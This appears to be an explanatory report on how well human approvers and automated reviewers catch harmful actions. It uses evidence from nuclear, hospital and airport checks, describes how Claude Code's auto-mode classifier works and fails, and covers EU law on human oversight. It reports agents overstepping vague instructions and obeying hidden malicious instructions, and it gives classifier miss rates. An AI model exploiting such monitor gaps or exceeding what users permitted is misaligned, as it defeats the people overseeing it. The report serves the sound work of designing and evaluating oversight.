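Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long had to estimate how often two people will both fail, or one person will fail at both of two tasks. They usually use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

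THERP has five levels of dependence between one action and the next. Suppose that each approver, working independently, would wrongly approve a harmful request with probability N. If one approver has already made this mistake, the chance that the next one makes it too is:

No dependence: N

Low dependence: (1 + 19N) / 20

Moderate dependence: (1 + 6N) / 7

High dependence: (1 + N) / 2

Complete dependence: 1

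In each formula, the next approver either simply repeats the mistake or judges the request independently. The chance that they simply repeat it is one in seven under moderate dependence and one in two under high dependence.

Multiplying the result by N gives the chance that both approvers make the mistake. With N = 5% and moderate dependence, the second approver errs in 18.6% of the cases where the first has erred, so both err in 0.93% of all cases. The table also includes N = 40%, the error rate of the manager who detects 60% of frauds.

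| Dependence | Both err, N = 5% | Both err, N = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 16% |
| Low | 0.49% | 17% |
| Moderate | 0.93% | 19% |
| High | 2.6% | 28% |
| Complete | 5% | 40% |

Two careful approvers are about ten times as likely to make the same mistake if their judgments are highly dependent than if they are independent. A third approver widens the gap. If three people each have a 5% error rate and judge independently, all three will wrongly approve one in 8,000 harmful requests. If the second and third are each highly dependent on the person before, all three will wrongly approve about one in 73.

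Dependence between approvers also raises the payment size at which a second approval is worth its cost. In the earlier example, a second approver who detected 60% of frauds was worthwhile for payments above about £2,000 to new accounts. Under high dependence, that person catches only 30% of the frauds that the first approver missed, so the threshold roughly doubles to about £4,100.

The figures for each level are rough. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for the figures of one in 20, one in seven and one in two. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

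Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the errors of students operating a simulated nuclear plant. They rewrote the formulas as a single one, in which a is the chance that an error simply carries over:

P(next error, given an error) = a + (1 − a) × N

For eight pairs of actions, the study's estimates of *a* ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which a student got both actions wrong, so the individual values are unreliable. The same student also performed both actions in each pair, whereas a company needs to know how one approver's errors relate to another's. The study supports measuring dependence, but it does not provide a value to use for payments.

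Approvers who don't influence each other can still make the same mistake, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose that nine in ten forged invoices are crude and every manager spots them, while the tenth is skilful and each manager misses it half the time. Each manager then misses 5% of all forgeries. Two managers working in separate buildings would both miss a quarter of the skilful ones, or 2.5% of all forgeries, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. Under a 2-of-3 rule, half of the skilful forgeries would get through, the same as with one manager.

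### Approvers who rely on the same false information

A similar problem arises when every approver works from the same source and that source is wrong. In November 1991, a cancer patient in the United States was about to have the last of five radiation treatments to the nose. The physicist who had run the earlier sessions was unavailable. A colleague picked up a chart to the left of the control console and entered its settings into the machine, which printed them out. The colleague and a resident doctor then checked the printout against the chart, and the two matched.

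The chart belonged to another patient, and the right one was on the other side of the console. Comparing the chart with the printout could reveal a typing error but not the use of the wrong chart, because the two would have matched no matter who was in the treatment room.

After the treatment had started, an observer asked how long it would take. The doctor said about a minute and a half, and the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The disagreement led the doctor to recheck the chart and discover the mistake. By then the patient's lips had received radiation meant for someone else, although the patient had shown no ill effects by the time investigators visited. The question exposed a mistake that the formal check had missed because both people relied on the same document for the check, while the doctor's answer to the observer apparently did not come from that document.

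Approvers of electronic transactions are in a similar position when they depend on a screen. In February 2025, authorised signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens.

Binding and digital signatures do not prevent approvers from being misled by a false display, because they cover the transaction and not what the approvers saw. Requiring more approvals does not solve the problem either. Suppose that one harmful request in 1,000 comes with a false display that convinces everyone, and that each approver otherwise wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, about 0.22% of harmful requests get through. Requiring all five approvals reduces the chance that all five independently make a mistake to about one in three million, but just over 0.1% of harmful requests still get through because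 the false display convinces all five.

The invoice company would have the same weakness if its finance manager and security specialist both relied on the agent's summary. Their different expertise may not help unless at least one of them checks the original emails or calls the supplier.

### Double-checking of medicines

Hospitals have tested the value of a second person more directly than banks have. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, each nurse separately verifies the drug, dose and other details. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by saying "this is 5 milligrams of morphine" while holding out the syringe.

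In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. It explained the procedure step by step and told nurses not to share details beforehand. This is what the observers saw:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
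| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure, however minor, from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.

The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check after adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher). The study therefore does not rule out a useful benefit, partly because so few doses went without a check. It also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, since nurses hardly ever did them.

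A second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which the researchers estimated would cost the hospital about A$2.7 million a year.

The results were better when nurses could choose whether to ask for a double check. Policy did not require one for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses asked for one on 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses than for the rest, although nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, so they may have sought help when they were unsure and a colleague could be most useful. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking. Such differences may explain part of the result despite the researchers' adjustments.

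Other research on ordinary wards is similarly inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, rated three as good quality. Only one of those found a significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested independent checks in simulated wards with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 sessions, two nurses prepared medicines containing planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes independently as a pair.

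| | Errors detected, one nurse | Errors detected, two nurses |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Independent checking helped experienced nurses. The apparent decline among less experienced nurses could have been due to chance, but they showed no sign of a benefit. Pairs also took about five minutes longer on each set of medicines.

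A single nurse missed 33.7% of the planted errors. Two equally good nurses would together miss 11.4% if they made mistakes independently. The pairs actually missed 22.3%, close to the 22.5% that THERP's formula for high dependence predicts.

That agreement suggests that a company should not assume that its approvers make errors independently just because they work separately. It does not validate the formula, since a single comparison could match by luck, and it does not identify the cause. Some planted errors may have been hard for everyone to see, and nurses may have tried less hard in pairs.

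*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, points out that documentation of a double check does not establish that the check was independent or that the nurses were thinking about it. Similarly, an invoice system's log can prove that two managers approved a payment, but not that the second did more than rely on the first one's approval.

### Diffusion of responsibility

People may feel less responsible for a decision when others share it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A manager who is one of three approvers may reason that the other two will catch any fraud. If all three reason this way, nobody checks. Social loafing is the related tendency to put less effort into a task in a group than alone.

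Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, reviewed checks at a British nuclear operator and found that staff relied on two-person checks in the belief that someone else would spot any errors. The checks had become habitual, and people who checked a superior's work did not always raise their concerns. Watson and Sides do not report how common these problems were or how many errors they caused.

In the trial of independent medicine checks, nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The first checker had no colleague's answer to copy, so copying cannot explain the difference. Knowing that another nurse would check afterwards may have made them less thorough, although the result does not show what they were thinking.

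A colleague can also talk someone out of a justified doubt. In an earlier simulation, researchers planted errors for 43 pairs of intensive care and emergency nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found the errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to use a single check. In some of the double-checking pairs, one nurse raised a concern and the other falsely reassured them or hurried them along.

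Whether approvers can see each other's decisions may matter as much as how many approvers there are. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with people who searched images for a letter, a task designed to resemble reading breast X-rays. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs as the first or second inspector.

In one experiment, inspectors knew that a partner was inspecting the same images but could not see what the partner had found. They searched no less thoroughly than people working alone. In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had placed the marks, and they were always correct for the first 240 of 320 images. The second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors and 7.6 seconds for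 people working alone.

Only the gap between the first and second inspectors was statistically significant. The experiment therefore did not show social loafing, which is usually defined as people making less effort than they would alone. The first inspectors may have worked harder because they knew a partner would see their results. If so, letting colleagues see each other's decisions has opposite effects on the two people.

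For the last 80 images, Cymek stopped marking targets, as if the first inspector had become tired. The second inspectors found about three of the nine targets now unmarked, roughly as many as people working alone. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors, the teams found about six. The teams also raised more false alarms over the whole experiment, averaging 4.3 compared with 1.6 for one person.

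Other experiments that Cymek reviews found larger losses. In two simulations of a chemical plant, people who monitored an automated system in pairs checked its decisions less often than people who worked alone. In one simulation, the two partners together checked no more than one person working alone. In another experiment, people looked for errors in a document after a colleague had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the colleague was highly reliable, but not when the colleague was less reliable.

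Workload may explain some of the variation. In an earlier study, second inspectors who had three simultaneous tasks and saw a reliable partner's ratings cut their effort substantially, whereas Cymek's participants had only one task. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also differed in other ways. If it is right, the finance manager who approves payments between meetings is at greater risk than single-task experiments suggest.

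Two approvers can miss fewer frauds than one, even if each is less careful than a single approver would be. Suppose a manager working alone would miss 5% of frauds. If two managers make independent mistakes, each could miss up to about 22% before the pair did worse, because 22% of 22% is about 5%. If their errors are highly dependent, the limit is only about 9%. A modest loss of attention can therefore cancel the benefit of a second approval when the approvers share a screen, a summary or a mistaken belief.

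## Ways to make approvers check, and automated reviewers

If approvers miss most harmful requests, an organisation can try to make them check more carefully or have software do some of the checking. Researchers have tested several ways to improve human checks, but mostly on airport screeners, doctors and students rather than on people who supervise AI agents.

### Showing what an action would do

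Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can't tell from the request that the file contains the invoices the user wanted to keep private.

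*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, uses this example and compares four ways of displaying such requests. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each display. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

The plainest display gave a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the log but combined them into a statement of their overall consequence. In the auditor example, it stated that the agent would send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. The volunteer still had to judge whether this broke the user's instructions.

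| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all, and the benefit of organising it into a consequence statement is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the consequence statement than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

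The better displays made people more suspicious as well as better informed. When the consequence statement replaced the short description, d′, which measures how well people tell harmful requests from sound ones, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. Their leaning towards approval, c, fell from about 0.75 to 0.19. Greater suspicion is a drawback when most requests are sound. If the same rates applied to 100 payments to new account numbers, four of them fraudulent, the consequence statement would stop about one more fraud than the short description and hold up five or six more honest payments. That would be worthwhile if a fraud costs £18,400 and a wrongful refusal costs £500.

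The rates might not hold outside the study, because half of its requests were harmful and people become less alert when harm is rare. The consequence statement was also no better than the log when the harm depended on several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either display.

A false statement could mislead every approver who reads it, so the software in the study builds its statements from its own record of the agent's actions, never from the agent's account of them. It also links each statement to the events it is based on. The researchers did not test whether people would notice a false statement.

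### Seeded tests at airports

Seeded tests are much older than AI agents. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar operators and factory inspectors. Many airports now do this with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals that the threat was false. The screener then has to examine the bag again without the added picture, in case it contains a real threat.

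Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million threat image projection tests, which 728 screeners took over four years at a European airport (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). The target was to show a false threat in 2.9% of bags.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 such covert tests. A screener whose detection rate on false images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item, so the false images measured a relevant skill.

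The fake images were, however, easier to detect than real items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of such images, and about a third looked unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues. An organisation should therefore expect an approver who catches 90% of its fake requests to catch a smaller share of real ones.

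Comparing individual screeners takes many tests, since some get harder images than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of tests:

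r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the present reliability and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many tests. Doubling the number of tests from 100 to 200 raises reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82.

The airport needed 159 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.8 in the first six months, but 324 in the last six months. Average scores had risen, which left less room for differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images, but they recommend replacing easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

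### What 20 tests can prove

Few companies could test a finance manager as often as an airport tests its screeners. If 3% of the 50 invoices a manager reviews each week were fake, the manager would face about 78 tests a year.

Suppose the manager has taken 20 tests and caught 18 of the fakes. The observed detection rate is 90%, but a manager with a somewhat lower or higher true rate could easily have had the same result. Wilson's formula gives a range of plausible rates:

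(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The observed rate, p, is 0.9, the number of tests, n, is 20, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 70% to 97%, so the manager might be missing anywhere from 3% to 30% of such requests. Catching 180 out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 85% to 93%.

A company can learn about a group of approvers much sooner than about any one of them. Anthropic tested each of its 1,053 participants only once, which measured the group's detection rate precisely but revealed almost nothing about each person.

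### Do seeded tests make people more careful?

Seeded tests might also improve detection by making harmful requests less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets in an ordinary session and 75.6% in a session with seeded tests, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

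The tests helped only with the kind of target they contained. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When every seeded test contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. So if a company tests its manager only with changed account numbers, the manager may not get better at catching duplicate invoices.

The students also took far more tests than most approvers would tolerate. Becker and colleagues mixed 50 seeded searches with 150 real ones, equivalent to one fake invoice for every three genuine ones. The benefit seems to have come from making targets appear more common rather than from telling students whether they were right, so testing approvers much less often might help less.

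Fake requests create some work for the people who run the system. The enforcement point has to recognise each fake and refuse to pay it even if the manager approves it. The company also has to count wrongful refusals, which the airport study could not measure.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the results in performance reviews. Approvers who know their score matters may also focus on spotting tests instead of judging requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining.

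### Typing the details again and waiting

Hospitals have tested small extra steps that make doctors and other staff confirm which patient an order is for. Researchers counted mistakes by looking for orders that someone placed, quickly withdrew and then placed for a different patient. The main randomised trial of this approach ran between December 2010 and June 2011 (Washington University in St. Louis, 2013).

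The trial tested two confirmation steps, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. A third group had neither step. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) says that typing the details reduced mistakes by 41%. That paper reports on an emergency department that later introduced the same requirement for eight weeks.

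Five emergency departments in New York City tried a delay instead. Staff had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity.

| Obstacle | Type of study | Reduction in wrong-patient orders | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing the patient's details | Randomised trial | 41% | 6.6 seconds per ordering session |
| Typing the patient's details | Before and after, one department | 35% | 6.2 seconds per ordering session |
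| A 2.5-second delay, then confirmation | Before and after, five departments | 30% | 2.1 minutes per shift |

NEJM Journal Watch reports that the delay reduced wrong-patient orders from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 and took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each mistake it prevented. Two years later, the reduction was still 25%, according to The Hospitalist, so staff had not become so used to the pause that it stopped working, although a before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes. All three studies counted only mistakes that staff noticed and corrected themselves.

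These obstacles work against slips, such as when a doctor knows the right patient but has opened the wrong record. Fraud is harder to catch, because a manager who copies the account number from a forged invoice will type the forged number. For an independent check, the manager would have to get the number from another source, such as a phone call to the supplier, and type it without seeing the agent's version. The software could then compare the two.

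Waiting also does little to help people notice harm once they have stopped expecting it. Becker and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets. In the New York hospitals, the delay came with a request to confirm the patient's identity, so the delay may have contributed only part of the benefit.

The 24-hour wait before a large payment gives other people time to object, so it does not depend on the approver's attention. A company could measure the wait's value by recording how many payments people stop during it and how many of those turn out to be fraudulent.

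### Written reasons and first opinions

A system can require approvers to explain their decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking, at high-stakes moments, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They give no results for approvers of AI agents. The closest evidence comes from the Shanghai hospital, where doctors dropped far more prescriptions when they had to revise them or give a reason than when they saw only a reminder. However, the reminders and the stricter alerts covered different kinds of problem.

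An approver can fill an open text box with "routine payment" every time. A question such as "Who at the supplier confirmed this account number, and when?" is harder to answer without checking, and an auditor can verify the answer later. The system should ask for reasons for approvals as well as refusals, because a form that appears only after a refusal gives a busy manager another reason to approve.

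Approvers can also record their own opinion before they see the agent's. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this prevents anchoring, in which people settle close to the first answer they see. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists an earlier system that required users to decide first, and another that hid the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds. For an invoice, the manager might see the order and the supplier's records, decide how much to pay and to which account, and only then see the agent's proposed payment.

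Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance on AI. A company that chooses its software by user satisfaction could therefore remove the features that make approvers check.

### Rotation, breaks and caps

European Union rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that regulators set this limit although little was known about how performance changes over time. Some evidence supports short sessions when work is intense. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of screeners with a high workload, whose detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on.

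A break can help with tiredness but may not reverse a change that builds up over months. Yu and colleagues found that the code reviewers they followed approved more of the agents' work as they gained experience. If habituation caused the rise, moving reviewers to other work for a while might help, but Yu and colleagues did not test this. The replacements might also know less about the code. Similarly, at an invoice company, a manager from another department may be more alert but will not know which suppliers recently changed banks.

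A cap limits how many requests one approver handles in a session. Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues tested one. A cap alone would probably not be enough, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

When an approver reaches the cap, the system has to hold further requests or send them to someone else. If it let them run unapproved, approval would no longer be an enforced precondition. A company with 200 requests a day and a cap of 50 would need four approvers. It may be cheaper to send people fewer requests, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend having software check whatever needs no human judgement.

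### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code goes further, because a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, also handles many decisions that require judgement. The user's permission rules take effect first. Most file reads and edits within the project folder then go ahead without review, since a developer can usually inspect and undo them later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

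Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removes the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of a web page, so that hostile text cannot influence the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but mistaken argument could convince the classifier too.

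If the agent wants to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, a classifier that can't see the agent's explanations and results can't tell whether the agent looked the ID up or made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse at catching the agent's mistakes when it could see the explanations and results.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the effect on an early version:

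| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed (52 real mistakes by the agent) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial examples) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage reduced unnecessary blocks by about 95% but let more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

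### What auto mode refuses and when it asks a person

Auto mode blocks some actions even if the user has asked for them. Anthropic calls these "hard" denials, and the only built-in rule covers sending code, passwords or other sensitive data to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

The user can lift the other blocks by describing the exact action. By default, these blocks cover many actions, including deploying software to live systems, deleting large amounts of cloud storage and overwriting a shared code history. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not permit it to overwrite the history, but asking it to overwrite a named branch does.

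Both kinds of denial depend on the classifier recognising the action. If a company needs a firmer guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the permission settings, which takes effect before the classifier runs. The classifier also enforces instructions that a user gives in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", but the same advice applies because compaction may remove the message, as Summer Yue believed had happened to hers.

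When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and prompts the user about the next action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, the action does not go ahead, but the agent continues with other work.

If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, each independently, it would wrongly block three in a row only about once in 16 million sets of three. A run of blocks long enough to reach the limit of three therefore usually has a common cause. The agent may be repeatedly attempting something harmful, but Anthropic says that more often the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, such as which code repositories the company owns.

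### Results from real sessions

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It began with sessions from users who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data, where its safety systems had flagged the session for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A grade of 7 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

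Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

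Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions and did not assign users to a mode at random. People who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The comparison covers real work and is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it cannot establish how much of the difference auto mode caused. Anthropic would have to assign the modes at random and grade a sample of all sessions to establish that.

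Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not limited to known examples. Anthropic cautions that the miss rate may differ in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

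In another evaluation, Trajectory Labs tried to make agents follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the result is mainly evidence about the models, not the reviewer.

### A reviewer that follows fixed rules

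An automated reviewer can work without a model's judgement. The software behind the consequence statements in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* records which files the agent used to make each new file. It can use this record to block actions that break the user's instructions or that it lacks the information to assess.

The researchers tested the software on 120 runs in which an agent encountered malicious instructions. The agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 runs without the software and in six with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 harmless tasks without the software and 100 with it. A second agent had similar results.

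The software depends on complete records. When the researchers removed some of them, the agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks, because the software blocked whatever it could not assess. The paper suggests sending those cases to a person, with an explanation of what is missing. The person would then spend time on them instead of confirming cases the software can decide.

### The case for keeping a person

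Even a good automated reviewer misses some harmful actions, as the classifier did in Anthropic's study with paid testers. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results, and would rather run agents without access to any data or tools they could use to do harm. For example, an agent without access to the company's bank account can't empty it, even if the reviewer approves the attempt.

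Anthropic replies that the right comparison is with what people actually do, and the testers in its study allowed far more of the same commands. But it concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. A company can use seeded tests to find out how carefully its own approvers review actions.

A second objection is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent, since both are Claude models by default. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. An agent that oversteps a vague instruction has often made the same error. The classifier also missed a larger share of the agent's real mistakes (17%) than of the artificial data leaks (5.7%), which fits this explanation, although the two sets differed in other ways.

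Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one source of shared error, but their similar training can still lead both to make the same mistakes. Using a classifier from another company might reduce this overlap further. A person who reads only the agent's summary is not independent of the agent either.

It is also unclear who is responsible for an action that a model has approved. A manager who approves a fraudulent payment can explain the decision, learn from it and face consequences. A classifier cannot be held responsible, and the user may never have seen the request. Defenders of automated review can reply that a manager who clicks "approve" without reading has hardly made a decision either, and that a company can make a named person responsible for the reviewer's rules and results.

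That person needs real control over the rules. In Claude Code, an individual developer can add an exception that overrides one of the organisation's conditional blocks. To enforce its policy for everyone, an organisation has to use deny rules in the settings that its administrators control.

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. A company can enforce this with an ask rule for those changes and let the classifier review the rest.

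Automated and human reviewers can also work in sequence. Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and that an automated reviewer blocks 89% of the harmful requests and 0.4% of the others. If it sent every blocked request to a person, that person would see about 49 requests, nine of them harmful. Almost one in five of the requests they saw would be harmful, instead of one in 1,000, so they would have more reason to look for harm. They would also have far more time for each decision. The two blocking rates come from different tests, and one reviewer may not achieve both in practice. About one harmful request would also get through without a person seeing it, so a company would still want direct human approval for any action where a mistake would be unacceptable.

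## What the law requires of human approval

A law can forbid an action until a person has approved it, or require only that someone be able to oversee the machine that carries it out. Many rules on "human oversight" require only the ability to oversee, so an organisation can comply and still let a machine act before anyone has reviewed the action. Other rules, such as the trading rules behind the Citigroup fines, penalise weak controls without requiring a person to approve every action.

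### Two kinds of oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

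None of this requires the system to wait for approval. An employer could let software send rejection letters immediately while a trained recruiter watched and reversed any mistakes. A regulator might object that this was too little oversight, because oversight must be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy. But Article 14 contains no general rule that a person must approve each decision, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

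Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's name by matching a face on camera footage against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Software might not enforce that precondition, because developers can either build oversight measures into the system or leave them to the organisation that uses it. A police force might therefore rely on a written procedure, which an officer in a hurry could ignore.

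The two people may also be close colleagues, because a recital (an explanatory passage) quoted by Mishcon de Reya allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator. The word "separately" should rule out a second person who merely countersigns, but people may not follow the requirement in practice. The Sydney children's hospital also had a written policy of independent checks, and its nurses followed it for 1% of the doses it covered.

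The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, though the general duty of oversight remains. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For remote biometric identification and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. The amendments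 did not change the wording of Article 14.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies and comes closer to requiring approval. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A payment to a supplier company would normally fall outside the rule, because Article 22 protects individuals.

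A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This review can come after the decision has taken effect, so someone whose mortgage was refused by software may win the review too late to buy the flat.

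The leading case on Article 22 concerns advice that in practice determines the outcome. A lender refused a loan to a German applicant, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

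In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judgment relied on a German court's finding that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

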